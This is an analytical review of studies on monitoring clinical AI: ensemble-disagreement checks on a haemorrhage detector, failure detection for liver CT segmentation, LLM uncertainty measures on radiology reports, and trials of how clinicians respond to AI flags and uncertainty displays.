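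Hospitals usually buy image classifiers as closed products and see only the final output, so disagreement with other models is one of the few signals they can still use. *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* (Fang, Johnston and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that uses this signal to check a commercial product cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The product reports whether a head CT shows bleeding inside the skull. Five other neural networks analyze the same scan, and the monitor counts how many agree with the product.

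The five networks have different designs, but all were trained on the same public collection of 18,370 CT studies. The maker has not disclosed the product's training data, which may include that collection too.

Fang and colleagues tested the monitor on 2,919 CT studies from Stanford, 45% of which contained a haemorrhage.

| | Product right | Product wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All five networks agree with the product | 1,479 | 138 |
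| At least one network disagrees | 848 | 454 |

The product was wrong on 592 studies, and at least one of the five networks disagreed with it on 454 of them (about 77%). At least one network also disagreed with 848 correct outputs, so the product was wrong in only about 35% of the 1,302 disagreements. When all five networks agreed with the product, it was still wrong 8.5% of the time.

The preprint also splits each count into positive and negative cases, which match the 1,315 true haemorrhages only if "positive" refers to the product's output, not the patient's condition. On that reading, the product missed 532 haemorrhages and reported 60 that did not exist, giving a sensitivity of only 60% and a specificity of 96% on these scans.

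| Product's output | Wrong outputs | Wrong outputs with dissent | Share of dissents that are real errors | Share of unanimous outputs that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haemorrhage | 60 of 843 | 39 (65%) | 21% | 3% |
| No haemorrhage | 532 of 2,076 | 415 (78%) | 37% | 12% |

When the product reported no haemorrhage and all five networks agreed, about one scan in eight still contained one. The rate was this high because haemorrhages were unusually common in the test. If only 5% of patients had a haemorrhage and the error rates stayed the same, it would be just under 1%.

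The 138 errors shared by all the models mostly involved very faint haemorrhages or features that closely resembled bleeding. Of these, 117 were missed haemorrhages, so faint bleeding was probably the larger problem. In a separate analysis of 281 scans with detailed labels, blood volume was the best predictor of full agreement for patients with a haemorrhage, with larger haemorrhages producing more agreement. However, the monitor gave no warning about the faint haemorrhages that all five networks also missed.

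In *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI*, a policy brief on the same work, Fang, Cheuy and colleagues (2026) add that these cases are hard for radiologists too. A radiologist who sees full agreement on such a scan may feel reassured when a second look would help most.

The researchers also tried the monitor on an open-source detector that had come second in a public competition. They trained the detector on half of the public collection and the five networks on the other half, and got similar results. The detector and the networks therefore learned from different scans, but both halves come from one collection and may lack the same kinds of haemorrhage.

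### How prevalence and the cutoff change the false alarms

Flagging every scan on which at least one network disagreed with the product would have sent 45% of the test scans for another look, so Fang and colleagues set stricter cutoffs. The monitor flags a "haemorrhage" output if at least three of the five networks disagree, and a "no haemorrhage" output only if all five do. The team chose these cutoffs with radiologists after examining the product's accuracy at each level of agreement. They apparently used the same scans for this, so the results may somewhat overstate the monitor's performance.

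They then resampled the scans to imitate hospitals where 30%, 15% or 5% of patients have a haemorrhage, and assumed that radiologists would correct every flagged error. For "haemorrhage" outputs, accuracy rose by 4.7%, 11% and 38% relative to the product alone, with false-alarm rates of 0.89%, 0.45% and 0.14%. For "no haemorrhage" outputs, the gains were 3.4%, 1.4% and 0.41%, with false-alarm rates of 1.1%, 1.3% and 1.4%.

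The gains and the false-alarm rates are hard to compare because they seem to have different denominators. Each gain is relative to the accuracy of one type of output, but the false-alarm rates fit the other counts only if they are shares of all scans. Converting both to scans gives these approximate figures:

| Patients with a haemorrhage | Output flagged | Errors flagged per 1,000 scans | False alarms per 1,000 scans | Share of flags that are right, to the nearest 10% |
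|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Haemorrhage | 8 | 9 | 50% |
| 15% | Haemorrhage | 10 | 5 | 70% |
| 5% | Haemorrhage | 11 | 1 | 90% |
| 30% | No haemorrhage | 23 | 11 | 70% |
| 15% | No haemorrhage | 12 | 13 | 50% |
| 5% | No haemorrhage | 4 | 14 | 20% |

When haemorrhages are rare, more than half of the product's "haemorrhage" outputs are wrong, so a majority that disagrees with one is usually right. But "no haemorrhage" outputs are then nearly always correct, so most flags on them are false alarms.

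The preprint is unclear on this last point. It states that at 15% and 5% the false alarms for negative outputs "did not exceed" the accuracy gains, but its own figures at 5% are 1.4% for false alarms and 0.41% for accuracy gains. The policy brief states, more plausibly, that false alarms often outweigh the gains when haemorrhages are rare. *Stanford AIDE lab proposes radiology AI safety monitoring model*, Carey's news report on the version published in *npj Digital Medicine*, likewise puts the best balance for negative outputs at 30%.

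Even the corrected comparison gives a percentage point of false alarms the same weight as a percentage point of accuracy. At 5%, the trade-off is about 14 unnecessary reviews for four missed haemorrhages found, which many hospitals might accept. A bigger weakness is that the strict cutoff would leave unflagged 16 of the roughly 20 haemorrhages the product would miss per 1,000 scans. Flagging any disagreement would catch about 16 of those 20, but with more than 400 false alarms.

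It is also unclear which departments these prevalences describe. Stanford Medicine's *New AI Monitoring Method Helps Convey When to Trust AI Predictions* associates the highest prevalence with emergency departments and the lower ones with inpatients and outpatients. But in the preprint's own count of 8,935 studies, 34.8% of inpatient scans, 9.1% of outpatient scans and 6.5% of emergency scans showed haemorrhages. If that count is right, the emergency department is where flags on negative outputs would mostly be false alarms.

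Prevalence also matters when training the monitor. About 41% of its training scans contained a haemorrhage. In one comparison at 5% prevalence, five small networks trained on 918 studies detected the product's errors better than five large networks trained on all 18,370. Fang and colleagues suggest that the large networks had adapted too closely to the training prevalence. Adding networks generally helped, but four or five gave most of the benefit. The policy brief reports that performance also differed by patients' gender, age and race.

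### Checking the product against radiologists' reports

A hospital can also look for errors afterwards by comparing the AI's output with the radiologist's report. In *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance* (Flanders, Peng and colleagues, 2025), nine language models made this comparison for 29,766 head CTs from 14 hospitals.

 

Each model read the report's closing summary and judged whether it described a new haemorrhage. The product under review, from Viz.ai, had flagged 1,469 of the scans (4.9%).

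Two radiologists then reviewed 1,726 of the reports, mostly ones where a vote among the language models contradicted the product. They judged 236 reports, or 14%, too ambiguous or incomplete to classify. For example, they could not tell from a summary containing only "no change" whether there had been a haemorrhage at all. On the remaining 1,490 reports, Llama 3.3 70B recognised 85% of those that described a haemorrhage, with a specificity of 72%. Performance would probably be better on ordinary reports, because most of the reviewed reports were disputed.

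The language models also shared an error: they often counted swelling or bruising of the scalp as intracranial haemorrhage, because the prompt specified "intracranial" without explaining it. Voting offers little protection when the same prompt misleads most of the models.

Flanders and colleagues conclude that an ensemble is a more reliable judge than a single language model. Part of their evidence is that the product agreed better with the vote of all nine models (a correlation of 0.57) than with GPT-4o alone (0.52). But this doesn't show that the vote is more accurate, because the product and the vote could both be wrong. The radiologists had also seen the product's output before they wrote their reports, so if it led a radiologist to report a haemorrhage that wasn't there, this method would record the output as correct.

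### Six failure detectors on one liver model

*A Real-World Evaluation of Failure Detection for Liver CT Segmentation* (Bennett, Woodland and colleagues, 2026) is one of the few studies to compare several warning signals on the same real failures. It tested them on a model already in use at a Texas cancer centre, which outlines the liver on CT scans to help doctors measure it and plan surgery. An outline that leaves out part of the liver gives doctors false information about the patient, even though the model doesn't make a diagnosis.

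The researchers tested six warning scores on one scan each from 400 of the centre's own patients and 100 patients scanned elsewhere. The 500 scans came from 73 sites in eight countries. Three readers rated every outline. An outline counted as a failure if most of them thought it needed major corrections, meaning changes on at least a tenth of the liver slices. Outlines failed on 13 of the internal scans and 5 of the external ones.

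Three of the scores use only the model's output. They are the maximum class probability, the energy score, and the maximum class probability after dividing the logits by a constant called the temperature. The other three use disagreement among five copies of the model, each trained on a different selection of the same data. The system already runs all five copies to produce its outline, so comparing them takes almost no extra computation.

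The simplest ensemble score measures the copies' uncertainty at each point of the scan. Another compares the volumes they outline, two at a time, with the Dice score:

Dice = 2 × shared volume / (volume A + volume B)

If two copies each outline 1,500 ml and share 1,470 ml, the Dice score is 2,940/3,000 = 0.98. The warning score is 1 minus the average Dice score over all ten pairs. Volumes can overlap almost completely even when their edges differ, so Bennett and colleagues introduced a version that compares surfaces, measuring the share of surface points where two outlines lie within 2 mm of each other.

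| Warning score | Internal failures caught | Internal specificity | Internal AUROC | External failures caught | External specificity | External AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum probability | 7 of 13 | 80% | 0.64 | 2 of 5 | 52% | 0.60 |
| Energy | 4 of 13 | 85% | 0.55 | 0 of 5 | 60% | 0.37 |
| Maximum probability with temperature | 2 of 13 | 96% | 0.56 | 1 of 5 | 83% | 0.47 |
| Ensemble uncertainty | 10 of 13 | 63% | 0.78 | 5 of 5 | 54% | 0.97 |
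| Disagreement in volume | 11 of 13 | 77% | 0.91 | 5 of 5 | 76% | 1.00 |
| Disagreement in surface | 13 of 13 | 88% | 0.97 | 5 of 5 | 77% | 1.00 |

The ensemble scores clearly beat the output scores. The failures mostly involved unusual anatomy, such as an enlarged left lobe, several cysts or extensive tumours. The training data probably did not determine how to outline such cases, so the copies drew different outlines. The study did not include Mahalanobis distance or any other detector that compares a scan's features with a reference set.

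Surface disagreement flagged all 18 failures, but with so few cases, its true sensitivity could be as low as about 82%. It also raised about 46 false alarms on the internal scans and 22 on the external ones, so only about one flag in five marked a real failure.

The researchers used a separate group of 400 patients to choose each score's cutoff, taking the one with the largest difference between sensitivity and the false-alarm rate. For surface disagreement, that difference was 0.64 in that group but 0.88 on the internal test scans and 0.77 on the external ones, although a score would normally do worse on new patients.

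The definition of failure may explain this. A single radiologist judged the outlines used to set the cutoffs and failed 13% of them. The same radiologist failed 10% of the internal test outlines and 12% of the external ones, but only 3% and 5% failed by majority vote. The remaining failures were probably more obvious and so easier to detect.

The cutoffs also worked less well at other hospitals, where the false-alarm rate rose from 12% to 23% for surface disagreement and from 20% to 48% for maximum probability. A hospital that wanted to set its own cutoffs would first have to find enough failures, which is slow when the model rarely fails. It might have to do this again whenever the model was updated.

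### A faithful reading of a mistaken report

A language model's answer about a report can be wrong because the model misread the text or because the text itself was wrong. *Distinguishing Extraction Failures and Clinical Discordance with LLM Uncertainty on Radiology Reports* (Aguirre-Chavez, Malkasian and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of error at the University of California, San Diego.

Llama 3.3 70B read reports of CT scans of the heart's arteries and sorted the narrowing in each vessel into one of six categories, from 0% to 100%. To find reading errors, the researchers compared its answers with those of radiologists who had read the same reports. To find errors in the CT findings, they compared the answers with a later angiogram, the standard test for a serious blockage, in which doctors inject dye into the arteries through a thin tube.

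The main uncertainty measure was the smallest gap between the probabilities of the two most likely tokens at any point in the answer. A small gap means the model nearly chose another token.

The model misread 110 of 1,077 vessels, nearly always by one category. The more uncertain half of its readings contained 69 of these errors (63%) and 48.5% of the correct readings. A reviewer who checked all 538 vessels in that half would find errors in 13% of them, compared with 10% of vessels chosen at random.

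The gap was more useful when combined with the severity of the narrowing, the amount of calcium in the arteries and which vessel was being read. These three facts predicted reading errors fairly well even without the gap, partly because some categories were harder than others. The model matched the radiologists on 97% of vessels with no narrowing but on only 70% of those with 25% to 49% narrowing. The table shows the AUROC for several measures.

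| Measure | Reading errors, measure alone | Reading errors, with the other facts | Conflict with the angiogram, measure alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between the top two tokens | 0.58 | 0.86 | 0.52 |
| Perplexity of the answer | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.48 |
| Stated confidence | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.54 |
| Stated ambiguity of the report | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.54 |
| The other facts, without any uncertainty measure | 0.81 | – | 0.62 |

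Aguirre-Chavez and colleagues focused on the gap because it was the best measure when combined with others. A hospital that wanted a single simple flag would have done much better with perplexity.

No measure helped much to predict whether the angiogram would contradict the CT. The two tests disagreed about whether there was a serious blockage in 476 of 1,641 vessels, or 29%. Only 43.7% of these vessels fell on the uncertain side of the cutoff, compared with 46.3% of the vessels where the tests agreed. Adding the gap to the other facts raised the AUROC only from 0.618 to 0.625.

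The 138 vessels with both comparisons show why. The CT and the angiogram disagreed on 42 of them, and the model had read the CT report correctly for 38 of those 42. Suppose a report describes an 80% narrowing, but calcium blurred the scan and the true figure is 40%. The model should be almost certain that the report says 80%, and it would be right. Its uncertainty is about what the report says, and nothing in the report reveals the mistake.

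The instructions may also have removed some warning signs, because they required the model to choose the lower end of any range in a report. "Mild to moderate" always became 25–49%, which could turn a radiologist's doubt into a firm category. The model also rated each report's ambiguity, but this rating hardly predicted the angiogram result (see table).

Only one radiologist annotated each report, so some of the 110 reading errors may be differences of opinion. The 29% conflict rate applies only to vessels with a measured angiogram result, a group that left out many healthy vessels.

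Other detectors that use only the report would have the same limit. Several language models could all read the mistaken report correctly and give the same answer, and a sentence about an 80% narrowing would contain nothing unusual for an anomaly detector to flag. Catching the error would require other evidence, such as the scan itself or another test.

### A model's probability is not a patient's risk

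Clinicians often start from a pre-test probability, the chance that a patient has a disease before a particular test. In *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models*, Gao, Myers and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model's token probability, which measures how likely a word is to come next, could be used as a pre-test probability.

Researchers converted the vital signs and laboratory results of 660 hospital patients into text and asked two older open models, Mistral-7B and Llama 3 70B, about three conditions. Physicians had confirmed from the records that 43% of the patients had sepsis, 16% an abnormal heart rhythm and 11% heart failure. The researchers either took the probability of the token for "yes" or asked the model to state a percentage.

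Neither token probability nor stated percentages did better than guessing, with average AUROCs of 0.50 and 0.51. Token probabilities always fell between 0.323 and 0.337, so patients with and without sepsis got practically the same number.

This result also shows that calibration can mislead. The average gap between token probability and the frequency of disease was 0.07 for sepsis, 0.18 to 0.21 for abnormal rhythm and 0.21 to 0.25 for heart failure. A constant guess of 0.33 would give similar gaps of 0.10, 0.17 and 0.22 respectively, so the figure for sepsis looks good only because sepsis was common in this group.

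Stated percentages were also unstable. For heart failure, Llama's gap fell from 0.77 to 0.01 when the researchers added the patient's sex to the description. One extra word should not change a patient's estimated risk that much, and the low figure does not show that the model could tell who had heart failure.

The text contained the information needed for a better estimate. When Gao and colleagues trained a conventional classifier on the models' internal states, it did almost as well on sepsis as the same kind of classifier trained on the original measurements. Like a probe, this method must be trained on patients with known diagnoses. Repeated answers may not be a good substitute, since their AUROC was only 0.56 on the emergency department records that Eryılmaz and colleagues used.

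*Performance of Large Language Models vs Conventional Machine Learning* found the opposite pattern in predictions about sepsis, stomach cancer and leukaemia, where the raw probabilities clustered near 0 and 1. Adjusting them on cases with known outcomes made them about as well calibrated as the best conventional methods were without adjustment. But one common adjustment squeezed all the probabilities into a narrow band and made them less useful for decisions about two of the diseases.

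A newer model separated patients by risk better. In *Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage*, Ay, Tüfek Öztan and colleagues (May 2026) gave GPT-5.5 Thinking the records of 216 intensive care patients who had bled from a burst artery in the brain. The model had to predict which patients would later suffer damage from reduced blood flow. Its AUROC was 0.70 to 0.75, depending on how many days of data it received, compared with 0.71 to 0.76 for two specialists.

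The model's stated confidence was much less useful. About 25% of its high-confidence predictions were wrong. Predicting no complication for every patient would have been wrong for 60 of the 201 patients with a clear outcome, or 30%. The model's outputs were also highly repeatable, so asking again would seldom have exposed a mistake. Some of these mistakes were unavoidable, because records from the first days don't fully determine what happens later.

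### Scoring a list of diagnoses with another model

Doctors often work from a differential diagnosis, a list of conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms. An independent model could score each condition and flag the ones that fit the case poorly. Hirosawa, Harada and colleagues (2026) tested this on 392 published case reports, which are tidier than hospital records, in *Conditional Perplexity Scoring for Large Language Model−Generated Differential Diagnoses in Case Reports*. They used the same perplexity formula that Gorbett and Jana use to compare models.

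Three models from 2023 (GPT-4, Bard and LLaMA 2) had each listed up to ten diagnoses per case, and physicians had marked which were correct. A small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, was then used to calculate the perplexity of each diagnosis given the case description. Median perplexity was 43 for correct diagnoses and 133 for wrong ones, and the AUROC for distinguishing the two was 0.67.

Within a single list, the result depends heavily on the comparison:

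| Lists containing the correct diagnosis | Correct diagnosis beats the average wrong one | Correct diagnosis beats every wrong one | Original model had ranked it first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (340) | 89% | 24% | 63% |
| Bard (269) | 88% | 24% | 46% |
| LLaMA 2 (214) | 91% | 25% | 42% |

A correct diagnosis can easily have a lower perplexity than the average for the wrong ones, because a few very improbable diagnoses can raise that average enormously. If the wrong diagnoses have perplexities of 20, 30 and 5,000, their average is 1,683, so a correct diagnosis with a perplexity of 100 is below the average but only third lowest of the four. For choosing a diagnosis, the stricter comparison matters: whether the correct diagnosis has the lowest perplexity on the list. Reordering GPT-4's lists by perplexity would have reduced the number with the correct diagnosis at the top from 214 to 82.

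Perplexity also depends on how a diagnosis is worded. In one case, the correct diagnosis, lung inflammation caused by a cancer drug, had a perplexity of 19. The vague alternative "infection" scored 31, better than most correct diagnoses in the study, perhaps because it is a common word that fits many cases. Words shared between the diagnosis and the case description explained only part of the signal, with an AUROC of 0.57 on their own.

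Hirosawa and colleagues think the score should not be used alone to rank or filter diagnoses. It might do even worse on real notes. Doctors write case reports once they know the diagnosis, so the descriptions may hint at it. Qwen may also have seen some of these reports during training, since they were published in 2022. Notes from a patient's first day in hospital are shorter, less complete and written before anyone knows what is wrong.

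## What clinicians do with the flags

A flag prevents harm only if a clinician acts on it correctly. When Fang and colleagues estimated the benefit of their haemorrhage monitor, they assumed that radiologists would correct every error it flagged. Experiments with clinicians suggest that this assumption is too optimistic.

### Whether clinicians notice errors without help

Flags could help because clinicians seem to miss many errors themselves. *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026) summarises a September 2026 study in *npj Digital Medicine* that tested whether junior clinicians could identify hallucinations in GPT-4o's medical text during simulated encounters. The clinicians found 15.8% of the hallucinations, and 13% of the clinicians found none. Detection was no better when the clinical stakes were higher.

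Training in AI does not seem to be enough either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in summer 2025. The 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour AI course and could consult GPT-4o's suggestions on six fictitious cases. The researchers had inserted serious errors into one group's suggestions. That group's accuracy was 76%, Ashoo reports, compared with 90% for the group with error-free suggestions. The gap doesn't show how far the errors lowered accuracy below the physicians' unaided level, because the comparison group had correct suggestions. About 70% of participants consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the effect on those who read the errors may have been larger.

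Wrong advice had a smaller effect in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, where dermatologists classified 24 images before and after seeing AI advice. Their accuracy rose by 3% when the advice was right and fell by 7% when it was wrong.

The most encouraging result comes from colonoscopy. In *Experimental evidence of effective human–AI collaboration in medical decision-making*, Reverberi, Rigon and colleagues (2022) showed 21 endoscopists 504 videos of bowel lesions, first without an AI diagnosis and then, at least two weeks later, with one. Correct advice multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 3.48, while wrong advice divided them by 1.85. The system displayed no confidence score, but its label could change from frame to frame. The endoscopists gave more weight to advice that seemed more certain, so they may have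 treated an unstable label as a sign of uncertainty.

Checking a model's sources also exposes some errors. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested CORA, which retrieves guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites them in its answers. Forty-six physicians in dermatology each answered 16 questions, then saw CORA's answers and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

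For 192 of the questions, three physicians judged whether the cited sources supported CORA's answer. The published rates imply that at least two of the three found no support for 38 answers, 13 of which were wrong. CORA gave 24 wrong answers in all, so treating missing support as a flag would have caught just over half of them, with 25 false alarms. That is comparable to some of the automatic signals, but it requires a physician to read the sources for each answer.

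### Trials of uncertainty and disagreement displays

The trial closest to the signals in the earlier sections used disagreement between models. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 AI-trained physicians six written cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, serious errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on medical benchmarks and, for each case, a percentage rating and a traffic light based on the average of three models from different families. The trial's registration record, which the website Syfrah (2026) reproduces, gives the rules for the colours:

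- Red meant that the average confidence was below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy.
- Orange meant that it was at or above that level but below 100%.
- Green meant 100%.

The physicians with the display scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The score gave points for supporting evidence, opposing evidence and next steps as well as for diagnosis, so this does not mean they made 7.6% fewer wrong diagnoses. The difference is also an average over all six cases, so the display could have protected physicians from the three flawed recommendations, made them think harder about every case, or both. The physicians saw the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so the trial cannot show which one helped.

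The planted errors may also have made the traffic light look more reliable than it would be in practice. The three checking models did not produce these errors, so they were not especially likely to make the same ones. If ChatGPT made a mistake naturally, the checking models might make it too, and the light could then be green.

Lester, Rowell and colleagues (2025) studied right and wrong AI advice separately in *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists' Reaction Time and Decision-Making*. They asked 30 pharmacists to check whether photographs of pills matched a prescription. Each made 100 decisions without AI and 100 with it. Half saw only the AI's advice, and the other half also saw a histogram of 50 predictions, which was narrow when the model was certain and spread out when it was not. The researchers deliberately lowered the share of right advice from about 98% to 79%.

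| Pills and AI advice | Decisions in each AI group | Right without AI | Right with advice only | Right with advice and uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct pills, AI accepts | 900 | 94.6% | 99.2% | 94.1% |
| Correct pills, AI rejects | 240 | 94.6% | 81.2% | 86.2% |
| Wrong pills, AI rejects | 330 | 81.2% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| Wrong pills, AI accepts | 30 | 81.2% | 76.7% | 83.3% |

Lester and colleagues conclude that the uncertainty display protected pharmacists from advice to accept the wrong pills. But each pharmacist saw only two such cases, so the difference between 76.7% and 83.3% is 23 right decisions compared with 25. The histogram's clearer effect was to make pharmacists more cautious in general. Across all the advice, the group that saw it accepted about 16 fewer of 360 wrong fills but rejected about 34 more of 1,140 correct ones, so its overall accuracy was slightly lower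 (93.1% compared with 94.2% for advice alone). Lester and colleagues consider this worthwhile because a patient who gets the wrong medicine is worse off than one who waits for a second check. But in a real pharmacy only about 1.5% of prescriptions contain a dispensing error, so needless checks would outnumber the errors caught by a much wider margin than in the study.

Pharmacists with the histogram also decided 0.3 to 1.9 seconds faster than those with advice alone. They were on average seven years younger, which may explain part of the difference. But in *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists*, Tsai, Kim and colleagues (2025) used eye tracking from the same experiment and found that displaying uncertainty made pharmacists look longer at the original photographs. The researchers interpret this as extra mental work.

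Other studies measured trust, which can rise without any gain in safety. In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, nine physicians reviewed AI outlines of infected tissue with and without an uncertainty display. With the display, their average review time fell from 45.2 to 38.6 seconds and their trust rose from 3.2 to 3.8 on a five-point scale. Residents' trust rose from 2.8 to 3.7. These figures don't show whether the physicians found more of the errors in the outlines. Faster reviews and higher trust could equally mean that they found fewer.

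Some studies do not test the uncertainty display on its own. *Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists' performance in BI-RADS 4 classification* reports better readings of suspicious breast lesions, but the radiologists saw the model's certainty only together with a heatmap of the image, so the improvement could have come from either or both.

### Whether an unflagged output gets less scrutiny

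If clinicians treat a missing warning as reassurance, a detector could make the errors it misses more dangerous. A direct test would compare how carefully clinicians check the same unflagged error with and without a flagging system. None of these experiments reports that comparison, but several provide indirect evidence.

In the CORA experiment, citations seemed to reassure physicians even when CORA was wrong. When physicians with the right answer saw a wrong one from CORA, they kept their own in 23 of 25 cases (92%) if they thought none of the citations supported CORA's answer, but in only 8 of 23 (35%) if they thought at least one did. Apparent support also helped physicians who had started with a wrong answer. They adopted CORA's right one in 77% of cases with support and 34% without. However, Chanda and colleagues did not assign the support at random. A physician who already doubted their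 own answer may have been readier to see support for CORA's, so the citations may not have caused the whole difference.

A run of correct outputs may have a similar effect. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. The ten correct suggestions probably contributed to the errors, but the experiment had no comparison group without them.

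Low uncertainty scores are another form of reassurance. In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), five medical experts saw nine images of blood cells, each with a model's prediction and an uncertainty score. Six of the predictions were wrong, three with a high score and three with a low one. The experts agreed with the wrong predictions in 12 of 30 responses. The study concludes that scores alone do not prevent overreliance. But it had no group without scores, so it cannot show whether the scores reduced or increased agreement with errors.

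Diagnostic accuracy can also understate the influence of bad advice. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* showed residents wrong risk estimates for breast images. In 19.4% of the cases that the residents categorised correctly, they still changed the patient's management to follow the estimate. These cases would count as successes if only the diagnosis were scored.

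### How clinicians respond to false alarms

The pharmacist experiment measured the override rate, the share of alerts that a clinician rejects. Pharmacists who saw only the AI's advice overrode 81% of its false alarms and 8% of its justified alerts. With the histogram, the rates were 86% and 4%. Pharmacists could therefore tell false alarms from justified alerts quite well.

These rates probably won't apply to flags on diagnoses. The pharmacists could settle each alert in a few seconds by comparing two photographs, and 58% of the alerts were justified. To check a flag on a missed haemorrhage, a radiologist has to look at a whole scan again, and where haemorrhages are rare, most of the Stanford monitor's flags on negative outputs would be false alarms. Radiologists who dismissed most of those flags would usually be right, and might get into the habit of dismissing them all.

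Some false alarms also lead clinicians to make new errors. Without AI, pharmacists accepted 94.6% of correct fills, but with a false alarm they accepted only 81% to 86%. *Black Box Warning* cites similar evidence from electronic prescribing, where erroneous alerts increased the total number of prescribing errors. It also cites a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases. Counting a false alarm only as lost time therefore understates its harm.

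### One confidence level or minority diagnoses on request

The Stanford group proposes a single confidence level for each output, which is quick to read. Its monitor converts the number of networks that agree with the AI product into increased, similar or decreased confidence, and the radiologist then accepts the result, takes a closer look or asks for a second opinion. In their policy brief, Fang and colleagues argue that without a confidence level, clinicians must check every AI result themselves, and that clinicians are more willing to use a system when they know how certain its results are.

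The Karolinska Institute's MEDLEY proposal keeps the dissenting diagnoses as well. In *A new paradigm for medical AI* (Karolinska Institutet, 2026), its lead developer, Farhad Abtahi, explains that a model trained mainly on patients from one region may recognise a disease that others miss, and a vote would discard its answer. In a demonstration with more than 30 language models and invented cases, agreement ranged from about 48% on complex conditions to over 90% on well-established diagnoses. In one case, only a model trained on data from the Eastern Mediterranean named a genetic disease. MEDLEY would show the clinician that diagnosis along with information about the model's training.

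Thirty lists of diagnoses could overwhelm a clinician, so MEDLEY shows only the consensus and a summary of the uncertainty by default. The clinician can expand the view to see the minority diagnoses. The two designs would therefore look similar at first, but only MEDLEY would let a radiologist who sees "decreased confidence" find out what the other models suggested instead.

Neither design has yet been tested with clinicians. Stanford Medicine states that the monitor increased clinicians' confidence in more than half of cases, but the Stanford brief describes no experiment with clinicians. The figure probably refers to the 55% of scans on which all five networks agreed with the product. Abtahi describes the MEDLEY results as proof-of-concept observations and calls for studies that compare MEDLEY with a single model and with unaided clinicians.

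The traffic-light trial is the closest test of a single confidence level, and its result is moderately encouraging. Evidence on showing alternatives is less favourable. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* summarises an experiment with 101 radiologists and 2,020 assessments. Step-by-step explanations from a language model improved diagnosis the most, while a list of possible diagnoses made radiologists more likely to follow wrong advice. MEDLEY's lists would differ because they would show which models disagree and why they might. But clinicians would have to open them, and in the trial with GPT-4o about 30% of physicians never consulted the optional advice.

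### What regulators require

The EU's AI Act classes medical AI as high-risk and requires bias mitigation, transparency and human oversight. According to Abtahi, as of March 2026 there was no established way to certify a system whose value comes from combining several models. That could delay any product based on ensemble disagreement, including MEDLEY.

The US FDA has moved towards overseeing devices throughout their life, including their performance after release. Fang and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that there was still little guidance on how to monitor a model in real time and communicate its confidence. They want policymakers to consider making monitoring a condition of deployment, so that vendors have to support it. They also suggest that the American College of Radiology include monitoring in the AI accreditation process it is developing. The FDA has asked for feedback on how to regulate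 medical devices that use generative AI, and a group of Stanford scholars published its reply in October 2026.

For a regulator considering whether to require uncertainty displays, these experiments provide no evidence on whether the displays improve patients' health. The clinicians worked with written cases, recorded images and mock prescriptions, and none of the studies measured patient outcomes.
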